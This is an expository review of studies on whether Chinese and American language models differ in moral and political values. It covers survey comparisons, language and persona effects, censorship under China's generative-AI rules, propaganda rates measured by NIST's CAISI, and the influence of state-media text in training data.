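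Chinese models leaned toward American answers almost as much as American models did. On the WVS, similarity to Chinese participants was on average 0.30 lower than similarity to Americans, on a correlation scale from −1 to 1. If models represented their country's values, this gap should have been much smaller for Chinese models, or reversed. It was only 0.03 smaller, which implies a gap of roughly 0.315 for the American models and 0.285 for the Chinese ones. On moral foundations, the gap was about 0.175, and Haslett and colleagues detected no difference between the two groups of models.

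The two questionnaires have different weaknesses. On moral foundations, even the average Chinese answers looked slightly American, and on the WVS, some models refused questions. Models from both countries refused: the five missing from the main WVS comparison were three American models (Claude Opus 4, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) and two Chinese ones (DeepSeek-V2 and ERNIE 4.5). Eighteen of the 20 models were in at least one of the two WVS comparisons, one with personas and one without, and both comparisons showed the same pattern.

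A more serious limit is the choice of questions. The test uses only the 19 items on what is justifiable, out of 290 in the WVS. Haslett and colleagues picked them partly because they share one scale and partly because the survey has no Chinese answers to some others, including questions about political regimes. So the test covers personal and social morality rather well but does not cover politics, where a Chinese model might be expected to differ most.

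### The questions that separate Chinese people from the models

Haslett and colleagues recalculated the gap with one moral foundation, or one WVS question, left out at a time to find out which answers produced it. If leaving out a foundation or question brought the models closer to Chinese participants relative to Americans, it had contributed to the gap.

Among the moral foundations, only care had this effect. Care covers feelings about other people's physical and emotional suffering. American participants and models of both origins rated it above the other five foundations, while Chinese participants gave it only average ratings. Leaving out care narrowed the gap of 0.175 by 0.056, or about a third. Leaving out authority or loyalty widened it, by 0.028 and 0.015 respectively. On those two foundations, which one might associate with China, the models' answers were slightly closer to those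 of the Chinese participants than to those of the Americans.

On the WVS, the gap was spread more evenly across questions. The question about homosexuality contributed most, but it accounted for only 0.028 of the 0.278 gap, about a tenth, so the result does not depend on one controversial subject. The next largest contributions came from the questions about corporal punishment, casual sex and claiming government benefits to which one isn't entitled. Chinese respondents found homosexuality and casual sex less justifiable than Americans did, and found corporal punishment and wrongly claiming benefits more justifiable. Abortion and divorce contributed less.

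The Chinese models rated homosexuality, the item that contributed most to the gap, as slightly more justifiable than the American models did. This put the Chinese models further from the Chinese public than the American models were on that item.

Americans also disagree with each other on these items, so it is again unclear whether to call the skew American. Because the study covers only two countries, a model that answered like a typical Dane would probably count as American. Liu, Kaneko and Chu published scores for Germany as well as China, which help to show whether the skew is specifically American.

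| Model | Country of origin | Match with Chinese public: asked in English | Match with Chinese public: asked in Chinese | Match with German public: asked in English | Match with German public: asked in German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | United States | 0.824 | 0.831 | 0.844 | 0.849 |
| GPT-4 | United States | 0.815 | 0.853 | 0.847 | 0.877 |
| GPT-5 | United States | 0.835 | 0.860 | 0.883 | 0.880 |
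| Qwen2.5 72B | China | 0.827 | 0.844 | 0.854 | 0.882 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 0.795 | 0.847 | 0.828 | 0.869 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 0.817 | 0.850 | 0.854 | 0.872 |

All six models in the table match Germans better than they match Chinese people, whether the researchers asked in English or in the public's own language, although no German company built any of them. GPT-5, an American model, is the closest of the six to the Chinese public in both languages. This may be because it matched people everywhere better than the other models did.

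China was among the six countries that DeepSeek-R1 matched worst, partly because Chinese opinion is unusual. Liu, Kaneko and Chu also compared the publics with each other, and found that opinion in China, as in Bangladesh and Myanmar, is unlike that of most other countries. Any model that stays near the world's average will therefore differ from Chinese opinion. This makes a model's distance from China poor evidence that it leans towards American values, though the result still doesn't support the idea that a Chinese model has Chinese values.

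### Asking in Chinese, and asking for a Chinese person

The language of the question can also matter. In the table, switching from English to Chinese brought DeepSeek-V3's answers 0.052 closer to the Chinese public's, more than the gap between the best and worst of the six models in English. Liu, Kaneko and Chu made the same comparison across ten countries, eight languages and several kinds of prompt, and using the country's own language improved the match in over 82% of 240 cases.

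Haslett and colleagues found smaller effects in the same direction. On the WVS, being built in the participants' country raised a model's similarity to them by 0.008. Using the participants' own language instead of the other one raised it by about 0.04, about five times as much, and giving the model their nationality instead of the other had a similar effect to using their language.

Switching a model from English with an American persona to Chinese with a Chinese persona makes it more like Chinese participants and less like Americans. By the coefficients Haslett and colleagues report, these two shifts together would reduce the model's greater similarity to Americans by about 0.16, roughly half its usual size. Their conclusion that language and personas reduce the American skew only slightly therefore seems a little too dismissive. The models still stayed closer to Americans, though, and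 on moral foundations the same calculation gives a reduction of only about 0.06, against a gap of 0.175.

Other studies have found that the language of the questions affects the answers more than the choice of model does. Han and Liu, in *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, gave 260 WVS items to GPT, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. The answers grouped more by language than by model, even though two of the model families are American and two are Chinese. The Russian magazine *Profil* (2026) reports that a study by Russian researchers found the same. That study also found that Russia's GigaChat and YandexGPT reproduced the Russian context more accurately, which sounds more like knowledge than opinion.

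Changing the language of a prompt may change a model's answers without bringing them closer to the views of the people who speak that language. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) asked a multilingual model for moral and civic judgements in several languages and compared them with the WVS and its European counterpart. The judgements varied with language, but they fitted WEIRD countries best and did not preserve the moral differences between nations. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* found that writing in the local language made Claude's advice more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist, but did not change GPT-5.4's. Rystrøm and colleagues found that Google's Gemma models matched local opinion better as their language skills improved, but OpenAI's models did not.

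Sukiennik and colleagues asked five American and five Chinese models to answer as an American and as a Chinese person. Both groups of models imitated the American better than the Chinese person. Across all ten models, China's deviation ratio was 0.87, less than half that of the United States, though the ratio tends to be higher for unusual countries. The Chinese models also imitated Americans better than the American models did, in both languages.

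In the same data, American models matched Americans' answers better in English and Chinese people's answers better in Chinese, as expected, but the Chinese models did the reverse. Three of the five Chinese models were different sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, so a quirk of that model family could explain the reversal.

Sukiennik and colleagues infer that users needn't worry about Chinese models imposing misaligned values on them, because these models adapt so well to American culture. This doesn't follow, because giving a model a persona tests whether it can imitate a culture, and most users never assign one. The default answers that Haslett and colleagues collected are much better evidence, and they support the same conclusion for personal morality.

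### Studies that find a national difference

Other researchers have reported that Chinese models do reflect Chinese values. The earliest of these studies, by Xuelin Liu and colleagues in 2024, compared GPT-3.5 and Gemini with two Chinese models, ChatGLM-2 and Ernie. The American models expressed individualist values and the Chinese ones collectivist values. Haslett and colleagues object that the study compared the models with only one group of people, 30 Chinese university students. Xuelin Liu's team treated these students as stand-ins for Western people, on the theory that the young and educated are more individualist. Because the study didn't compare the models with the Chinese public, it can't show that any of them resembles that public. The two pairs of models may still have differed from each other, and these Chinese models were older than almost all of those in the later studies.

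Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that models answer like the people of the country that built them in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*. They took 281 statements, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned", from Kialo, a website for structured debates. They asked two American models (GPT-4.1 and Llama 3) and two Chinese models (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5) to set out the arguments on each side and then agree or disagree. Each statement counted towards one or more of Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. Agreeing to ban unpaid internships counted as a sign of low "power distance", the acceptance of unequal power. The American models tended to agree with the ban and the Chinese models to disagree. On all six dimensions, the two pairs of models differed in the same direction as Americans and Chinese people do in Hofstede's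 data.

The chart behind this claim uses only the statements on which the two pairs of models disagreed. Leaving out the agreements makes any two groups look far apart, but it doesn't explain why the differences run in the expected direction. The paper also gives scores for all the statements, on a scale from −2 to 2. When the American models answer in English and the Chinese models in Chinese, these scores still differ in the expected direction on five of the six dimensions, and the pairs score the same on the sixth. When all the models answer in English, the expected direction again holds on five, so language alone doesn't explain the pattern.

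But the differences between the American and Chinese averages are small. On power distance, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 scored −0.10 and −0.52, for an American average of −0.31, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 scored −0.43 and −0.04, for a Chinese average of about −0.24. The two American models are 0.42 apart. On all six dimensions, they differ from each other by more than the American average differs from the Chinese one. With two models per country, it is hard to say whether a gap of this size reflects the country or the particular models.

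Negru and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1 doesn't match China's cultural profile well. It scored low on power distance, and it was the most indulgent of the four models, although China scores low on indulgence. They suggest that DeepSeek and Qwen might express different sides of Chinese culture, or that DeepSeek's developers had international users in mind. The first explanation would make it very hard to show that any Chinese model doesn't reflect Chinese culture. The method has a few other weaknesses. Models from the same families as those tested helped decide what each statement meant, though four human judges checked a sample and mostly agreed with them. Google Translate produced the Chinese versions, and no Chinese speaker checked them.

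Segerer (2025), in *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, concluded that Chinese models differ from Western ones, but tested only one Chinese model, DeepSeek R1, against GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. The models answered a 40-item questionnaire, based on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's work, by rating how much each person described was like them. Segerer predicted that DeepSeek would rate benevolence and fairness higher than the other models did, and power and achievement lower. All three models rated benevolence and fairness highly, so the first prediction failed. DeepSeek did rate power and achievement lower, with an estimated effect of −2.08 on a logit scale, but the 95% interval runs from −5.28 to −0.10, so the true effect could be anywhere from very large to negligible.

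DeepSeek's explanations suggest a more mundane reason for its ratings than collectivism. It wrote that, as an AI, it had no personal ambitions and no wish to impress anyone. Gemini wrote the same about itself but still rated the statement as partly true, because its developers judge its performance. The two models differed in how they applied a question meant for people to a chatbot, which is weak evidence about Chinese culture. Segerer also had no human participants to compare the models with.

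DeepSeek R1 therefore looks the least Chinese of the models in one of these studies and is the only evidence of Chinese values in the other. The studies used different questionnaires and prompts, and either would have reported something else if it had picked another Chinese model. An interview in Smith School of Business' *The culture clash with AI bots* describes tests from February 2025 in which France's Mistral, China's DeepSeek and America's Claude all especially emphasized following rules, while other models put more emphasis on thinking and acting for oneself.

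Much of the remaining disagreement arises because the studies make different comparisons. Negru and colleagues ask whether Chinese models differ from American models in the way that Chinese people differ from Americans. Haslett and colleagues ask which people the models are closer to. Suppose the average Chinese answer is 0 on some scale and the average American answer is 10. If American models score 9 and Chinese models 8.5, the first comparison correctly shows a Chinese influence, and the second correctly shows that both groups of models answer like Americans. The small WVS effect in Haslett and colleagues' data, 0.03 against 0.30, looks much like this. The second comparison is the one that matters to a government that wants a model to share its people's outlook, because a user in Chengdu would still get answers close to the American average.

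### Newer models

The most recent models in Haslett's sample, such as Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2, date from mid-2025. The Economist's July 2026 test comes closest to repeating the study on newer models, although it did not compare Chinese and American models as groups. On its map, the American GPT-4o and the Chinese DeepSeek R1 are close together, while DeepSeek R1 and the later DeepSeek V4 Flash are at opposite ends of the scale from traditional to secular. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only one of the 25 models that the magazine found socially conservative, as quoted by Why Evolution Is True. Upgrading to a newer model from the same Chinese company may therefore bring a bigger change in outlook than switching to an American rival.

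*Do LLMs Have Values?* (September 2026) plots people and models together by their scores on ten values. People fall into five broad types, from the curious to the authority-minded, and nations differ mainly in their mix of these types. Wherever they were built, the models cluster tightly at the edge of the human range and vary less than any national population. The large commercial models are closest to the open-minded and optimistic types, while the small open models are more scattered. The plot reduces ten dimensions to two with a method that preserves close neighbours better than long distances, so the models' position at the edge is somewhat uncertain.

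The Economist's models look more spread out than these, probably because the magazine used questions chosen for how well they tell people apart. The models don't group by country on either map. The clearest outlier on The Economist's map is Grok, an American model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Its answers about religion are far more traditional than those of the other models.

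## On which subjects does a model's country of origin show?

Chinese and American models answer questions about divorce or casual sex in much the same way. They differ far more on heads of state, dissidents and massacres. Governments care a lot about what people hear on those subjects, so a political difference between two models may come from a government rather than its people.

### How 19 models describe political figures

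Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) make the broadest comparison, in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*. They tested six American models, four Chinese, three Russian and two French, and one each from Germany, Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. They asked about 3,991 politically relevant people instead of asking for opinions on issues. The people came from a database of notable figures on Wikipedia, and all were born after 1850 and have Wikipedia summaries in all six official UN languages. Just over half are politicians or soldiers. Westerners, especially Americans, are overrepresented, and Africans are underrepresented.

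The researchers first asked a model to tell them about a person, such as Edward Snowden, who leaked American surveillance secrets, without hinting that they wanted an opinion. They then pasted the reply into a new conversation with the same model, said that "someone" had written it, and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden, from very negative to very positive. Models refused this second question much less often when it came in a new conversation. The researchers ran the test in late 2024, in whichever of the six languages each model officially supported.

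Having a model write a text resembles ordinary use more than giving it a questionnaire does. But the same model then judges the text's tone, so two models' scores could differ because of the writing or the judging. For example, two models could write the same paragraph about a jailed activist but score it differently because only one took the word "convicted" as a sign of disapproval. Buyl and colleagues accept this and treat the score as a mixture of both. They could have separated the two by having one outside model judge every text.

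To find patterns among nearly 4,000 names, Buyl and colleagues had GPT-4 read each person's English Wikipedia summary and attach labels from a list of 61, adapted from a scheme for coding party manifestos. There are separate labels for supporting and opposing the European Union, for example. In an earlier version of the paper (2024), they warned that relying on English summaries may build a Western bias into subjective labels such as "Involved in Corruption".

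Each combination of model and language then had 61 scores between 0 and 1, each the average rating it gave to people with one label. The researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted mix of scores that varies most across the combinations, then the one that varies most while being uncorrelated with the first. The first mix, or dimension, accounts for 54.7% of the variation and runs from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. The second accounts for 11.3% and runs from criticism of China to support for a multipolar, free-market world. Answers in English, French and Spanish lie towards the progressive end of the first dimension, and answers in Arabic, Chinese and Russian lie towards the nationalist end.

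Ratings also differed by the region where a model was built. Western models rated people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups higher than other models did. Chinese models gave especially low ratings to China's critics. Russian models favoured people associated with Russia, the Soviet Union or nationalisation. But they also gave relatively high ratings to both friends and critics of the United States, which is hard to read as a coherent outlook.

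The regional scores can mislead because they are relative. For each label, the researchers subtracted the average of the four regions (Arab countries, China, Russia and the West) from each region's rating. Suppose models from three regions rate the champions of equality 0.70 and models from the fourth rate them 0.58. The average is 0.67, so the three regions appear 0.03 above it only because the fourth region's rating is low. Something like this may have happened here, since the eight labels on which Western models stand out as favourable are the same eight on which Arab models stand out as unfavourable. The Arab region also consists of only two fairly small models, Jais and Silma.

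The national difference is clearest in Buyl and colleagues' comparison of Chinese models answering in Chinese with American models answering in English. The people whom the American models rated much more highly were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while those whom the Chinese models rated much more highly were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

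Models from the same country also differ from each other. Google's Gemini was the most favourable of the American models to progressive causes, while xAI's Grok leaned towards national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to Grok, and Meta's were closer to Gemini. Among the Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan differed on whether they favoured the United States and Europe or China and Russia.

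### Whose ideology is it?

The paper's title overstates its evidence. Buyl and colleagues surveyed neither the developers nor the public in any country, so they had no measure of the creators' ideology to compare with the models. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, was more careful in an interview with Dolan (2026) for *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*. He said that the models' views match "what are commonly perceived to be the ideological views of their creators", and that the effects "may be relatively small when considered in isolation".

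It is also unclear which of the many people who shape a model count as its creators. If a nation's outlook were the main influence, Gemini and Grok should be close together, but they are at opposite extremes among the American models. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu's and Alibaba's models differ because Baidu builds for the Chinese market while Alibaba wants to compete abroad. This seems plausible, and it attributes the difference more to customers than to national character.

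Models from different regions also answered in different languages, which complicates the comparison. The three Russian models support only Russian and English, so half of their results come from Russian prompts, compared with about one in nine for the Western models. If Russian prompts make every model somewhat more nationalist, the Russian models will look more nationalist for that reason alone. In the comparison of Chinese models in Chinese with American models in English, both the maker and the language differ. Four of the American models also answered in Chinese, and all the Chinese models answered in English, so the data could show how much each factor contributes. Buyl and colleagues argue that region has an effect beyond language, but they call the two "closely intertwined" and did not try to identify causes.

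### What governments require

In China, one likely cause is the government's Interim Measures on generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes how these measures work. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". The Communist Party's list of these values includes democracy, equality, patriotism and friendliness, so it gives developers little guidance on what a chatbot must avoid. The prohibitions in the same article are more useful for deciding what to censor. They cover content that incites subversion or separatism, undermines social stability or harms "the nation's image".

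Under Article 17, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it launches a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had completed this registration, according to the research institute CEIAS. The Cyberspace Administration of China runs the process and also checks companies afterwards. During a campaign from April to July 2025, it reported that Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had become better at blocking politically sensitive content. Article 21 leaves penalties to other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law, whose maximum fines China raised from January 2026.

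The United States has a narrower rule. In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requiring federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order lists diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the ideology that developers should keep out of their models. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to write these requirements into contracts and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

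A company that ignores the Chinese rules can't legally offer its service to the Chinese public, while one that ignores the American order loses only government customers. The American order could still affect ordinary users if a company finds it easier to maintain one model than two. Each government decides what complies with its own rules. Buyl and colleagues warn that neutrality is so poorly defined that rules requiring it are open to political abuse. They would prefer rules that make developers disclose the choices that affect a model's ideology and that prevent a few companies from dominating the market.

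### Refusals, omissions and falsehoods

Pan and Xu tested whether Chinese models censor themselves more than others do. They asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. The questions came from events that the Chinese government had censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. The test is well suited to detecting Chinese censorship, but it can't show whether American models avoid subjects that are awkward for the US government.

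When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek's about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 2.8%, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o refused none.

Omissions are harder to count. The Chinese models gave shorter answers on average, even after Pan and Xu excluded refusals, but a short answer may simply be concise. Individual answers give clearer evidence. When asked about internet censorship in China, one Chinese model wrote that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law. It didn't mention the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, so a user who had never heard of it would have no reason to think anything was missing.

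Pan and Xu also counted "completely inaccurate" answers, which failed to convey the key facts. The rate was about 22% for DeepSeek and 8% for Baichuan and ChatGLM, compared with 6–10% for the American models. Baichuan refused most often but was no less accurate than the American models on this measure. The inaccurate answers included some evasions, like the one about internet censorship, as well as false statements. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. This might be censorship, but language models also make up biographies of people who appear rarely in their training data, and the American models' errors show that some mistakes can occur without a political cause.

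Albergotti (2026) reports a clearer case of a false statement that suits the government in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. A DeepSeek model said there was no evidence that detention camps for Uyghurs existed. A second model, trained on the first one's output, said the evidence showed that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

Besides regulation, training on text that censors had already cleaned may help explain why the Chinese models in Pan and Xu's study refused more often than the American ones, but it is probably not the whole explanation. If it were, the language of the question should matter a lot, because Chinese text is the most heavily censored. All the models did refuse more often in Chinese than in English, but that difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The gap between Chinese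 and American models was also much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, about topics that people in China can discuss or look up, so a general tendency of Chinese models to refuse, or a lack of technical skill, can't account for most of the overall gap.

The timing is also consistent with regulation being the cause. ChatGLM had the lowest refusal rate of the Chinese models and was the only one whose tested version came out before the Measures took effect. But it is a single model, and it came out of a university, which might also explain why it refused less often. Pan and Xu say they have not established cause. People arguing about one country versus another could also easily read too much into the results, which may not hold for newer models. Pan and Xu wrote the questions in June 2023, and three of the four Chinese models date from that year.

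Censored text may still affect models, including those from other countries. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found signs of this effect in every model tested. Fortune (2026) reports research suggesting that China's information controls affect American models, but reports no evidence that Beijing deliberately manipulated the companies.

### Official narratives in newer models

A model can answer every question and still repeat a government's position. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, tests Chinese models for this. In September 2025 it asked DeepSeek's models 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. It scored each model by the share of the Communist Party's talking points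 that its answers agreed with.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. The rates were fairly low, though. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) lists 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek V3.1, compared with 2–3% for the American models. CAISI ran the models on its own computers, so filters on DeepSeek's website can't have caused the difference.

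NIST's later *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that the model, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had expanded its questions by then, so the 26% doesn't show that Kimi was more likely to agree than DeepSeek V3.1. The gap between languages contrasts with Pan and Xu's finding that language mattered much less than the maker, but they counted refusals, mostly by older models. Moonshot may also have had less reason to restrict answers in languages that few of its Chinese users speak.

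CAISI, the evaluator, has a stake in the results. Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to assess Chinese models, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the DeepSeek results as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". This doesn't make the numbers wrong. But CAISI looks only for Chinese narratives, so a low score isn't evidence that a model is neutral in general. CAISI also doesn't report the score in every evaluation. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, covers only capability and cost.

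The German firm Aleph Alpha tested more recent models on 967 sensitive topics and published the results in September 2026. Models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers in only 17–41% of cases, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). In the rest, they repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused. A single figure for "unbalanced" answers doesn't show which of these a user would get, which matters because a refusal at least lets the user know to look elsewhere.

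Some Chinese models will criticise the government. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) describes a test by the American company Vals AI in which GLM-5.3 Flash began its answer with "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights. But CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reported the same month that Qwen had "no memory of Tiananmen Square". Chinese law applies to the makers of both models, so knowing the law isn't enough to predict what a particular model will say.

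Ozerov's measure of "pro-China lean" counts both agreement with China's official positions and any answer that sides with government authority on a question of principle. It therefore mixes up support for China with a general preference for government authority. A person in Cairo or Texas could favour strong government without any sympathy for China's government.

### Borders and enemies

Even on territorial disputes, a model's answers can depend on the language of the question as well as on where the model was built. *We're Cooked!* (Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov, 2026) summarises two earlier studies with different findings. Li and colleagues found in 2024 that models tend to favour the territorial claims of the country whose language the user writes in. If so, the same model could favour South Korea's claim to Dokdo when asked in Korean and Japan's when asked in Japanese. Kim and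 Kim found in 2025 that models adapt to the user's language on factual questions, but that on disputed questions they revert to the bias of the culture they were trained in.

Gorovaia and colleagues tested this less directly by asking eight models to translate recipes into the language of "the aggressor", "the enemy", "the coloniser" or "the neighbour", without naming any language. They wrote the requests in 17 languages and collected 15,680 replies. When the request was in Ukrainian, Georgian, Armenian or Azerbaijani, all eight models tended to choose Russian when they chose a language. None defaulted to its own maker's language, such as Chinese for the Chinese models or French for the French one.

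The four Chinese models made similar choices, and they named a wider range of languages than Claude or GPT-5 did. But Gemini's range was as wide as theirs, and when GPT-5 did translate, its choices were closer to the Chinese models' than to those of the other American models. The choice of Russian may reflect a common history in the training text, or just how much Russian text there is. Either way, a model's country of origin had little effect on whom it treated as the enemy. The results on Chinese dissidents were quite different, perhaps because no regulator has told developers which language a model should choose when asked to translate a recipe for an aggressor.

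### When is a government's line also the people's?

If a Chinese model states that Taiwan belongs to China, its answer matches the position of the Chinese state and quite possibly the view of most Chinese people. But the answer isn't evidence of public opinion, because a developer subject to the Measures would have good reason to produce it whatever the public thought.

It is difficult to check whether a Chinese model shares Chinese citizens' views on political regimes, because the World Values Survey has no Chinese answers to its questions on that subject. Even if it did, people who fear the consequences of criticising the Communist Party might not answer frankly. Citizens who do share the official view may hold it because censors have controlled what they read as well as what the model was trained on. A model that knows nothing of the Tiananmen massacre could resemble a young person in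 China who has never been able to read about it, but the state would have produced that resemblance.

Chinese models' views on personal morality give a further reason to suspect state pressure. Haslett and colleagues found hardly any trace of the Chinese public's outlook in the models' views on homosexuality and corporal punishment. If the models had absorbed that outlook from Chinese text, it should show there as well as in their views on dissidents. Chinese models differ from others mainly on subjects that the authorities police, and the difference shrinks on Pan and Xu's less sensitive questions. This isn't conclusive, since training could have erased a Chinese outlook on morality and left one on politics, but regulation is a simpler explanation for why the models differ on politics and hardly at all on morality.

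A democratic government's position is more likely to have public support, as South Korea's very likely does on Dokdo, but this varies by subject. Americans disagree sharply about diversity programmes, and a model adjusted to satisfy Trump's order would reflect the administration's position in that dispute. A later president could revoke the order, and companies might then reverse their adjustments even if Americans' values had not changed.

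## At which stage of training does a country's influence enter?

Models from several countries share a secular, individualist and socially liberal skew on personal questions. Content rules may explain why a Chinese model avoids discussing a dissident, but they can't explain this shared skew. Pretraining is the first stage to check for its cause, because developers everywhere draw on much the same web text.

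### The weight of English

An attitude expressed in a million passages of pretraining text affects a model far more than one expressed in a thousand. Models generally use the same weights for all their languages, so what a model learns from English can also affect its answers in Thai or Swahili.

Developers outside the English-speaking world can hardly avoid training on a lot of English text. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues, 2024) puts English at half of the world's websites. A company in Seoul or Abu Dhabi that needs trillions of words will find more of them in English than in any other language. Even DeepSeek, which could draw on the whole Chinese web, reported only about 12% more Chinese than English in the pretraining text for its V2 model.

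Kazemi and colleagues tested whether a language's share of the web affects how accurately a model predicts the values of that language's speakers. They had OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o answer 94 World Values Survey questions as a citizen of a given country, in that country's language, for 21 country-language pairs. The language's share of websites accounted for 72% of the variation in GPT-4-turbo's error rate and 44% of the variation in GPT-4o's. The error rate was more than five times as high for the languages with the fewest websites as for those with the most.

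These figures probably overstate the effect of text. Languages with few websites tend to be spoken in poorer countries, whose survey answers differ from Western ones for other reasons. The scoring is also stricter for countries with low averages, because an answer counts as an error if it is off by at least half the true value. If a country's average is 2 on a ten-point scale, an answer of 3 is an error, but if the average is 8, an answer of 5 is acceptable. Countries whose respondents consider divorce or homosexuality almost never justifiable will therefore have more errors. The models were also answering as people from particular countries, so the test measured how well they imitated those people rather than how they answer by default.

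Kazemi and colleagues left Mandarin out of their main results after finding an unusually high error rate for China. Chinese has far more online text than Hausa or Shona, which they kept, so the amount of text can't be the only factor, and who wrote it also matters.

### State media in the training data

A government that controls its country's press also controls much of the text that foreign companies can collect in that country's language. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, May 2026) argues that this already affects American chatbots.

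Their broadest evidence is an audit of 37 countries. In each, at least 70% of the world's speakers of the national language live in that country, so its media probably supply much of the text in that language. This rule excludes languages such as Spanish and Arabic. For each country, the researchers asked two GPT and two Claude models roughly 134 questions about the country, its leaders and its institutions, in both English and the national language. The answers were translated into a common language, and another model judged which of the two was more favourable.

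The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in its own language was more favourable than the answer in English. For the countries with the freest press, the two answers were about equally favourable, or the English one was slightly more so. The pattern also held when Spanish replaced English as the comparison language, and it disappeared when the questions were about the United States or China instead of the speakers' own country. But a correlation across countries can't show that state media caused the difference. People in countries without a free press might write warmly about their rulers out of conviction or fear, even where no official tells them what to write.

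To trace the mechanism, Waight and colleagues studied China, where they could identify text that the state had helped produce. They had about 531,000 newspaper articles that an earlier study had traced to government scripts, and about 199,000 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They searched for these articles in CulturaX, a public training dataset made from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Two documents counted as a match if they shared enough five-word sequences. Research assistants checked borderline matches and judged that 86–95% of them involved copying.

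More than 3.1 million Chinese documents in CulturaX matched, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a company that blocked those sites would still collect most of the matching documents.

According to the paper, the matches outnumber pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia by about 41 to 1, but this compares copies found anywhere on the web with pages from a single site. When the researchers searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio was 12 to 1, which is still large.

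OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the researchers looked for traces of it in the models. They picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were distinctive of the state-coordinated articles, gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it could supply the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. By the researchers' estimate, the phrases from the articles were less predictable than the common ones, even though official language is formulaic. The models had therefore probably seen the text in training, though this doesn't show that it changed their opinions.

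An experiment with Llama 2, an older Meta model that had been trained on very little Chinese, gives more direct evidence. Waight and colleagues continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents: government-scripted news, other news from state-controlled media on similar topics, or general web pages. They gave every version the same post-training in English and asked each one 144 questions about Chinese politics. After the model was trained on only 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two sets of documents also made the answers more favourable, but by less.

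When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. The version trained on scripted news answered no and described China as a democratic country. But the 80% figure measures how often answers became more favourable, and most changes may have been smaller than this one. The state's articles also came last in the model's training, and later text tends to have more influence than earlier text. In a commercial model's training data, such articles would be scattered among trillions of other words.

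The last part of the study tested commercial models for the same effect. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for other questions. When a model did the judging, the figure for questions about China was 84.0% for GPT-4o's answers and 88.2% for Claude Opus's. The result held for questions that real users had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

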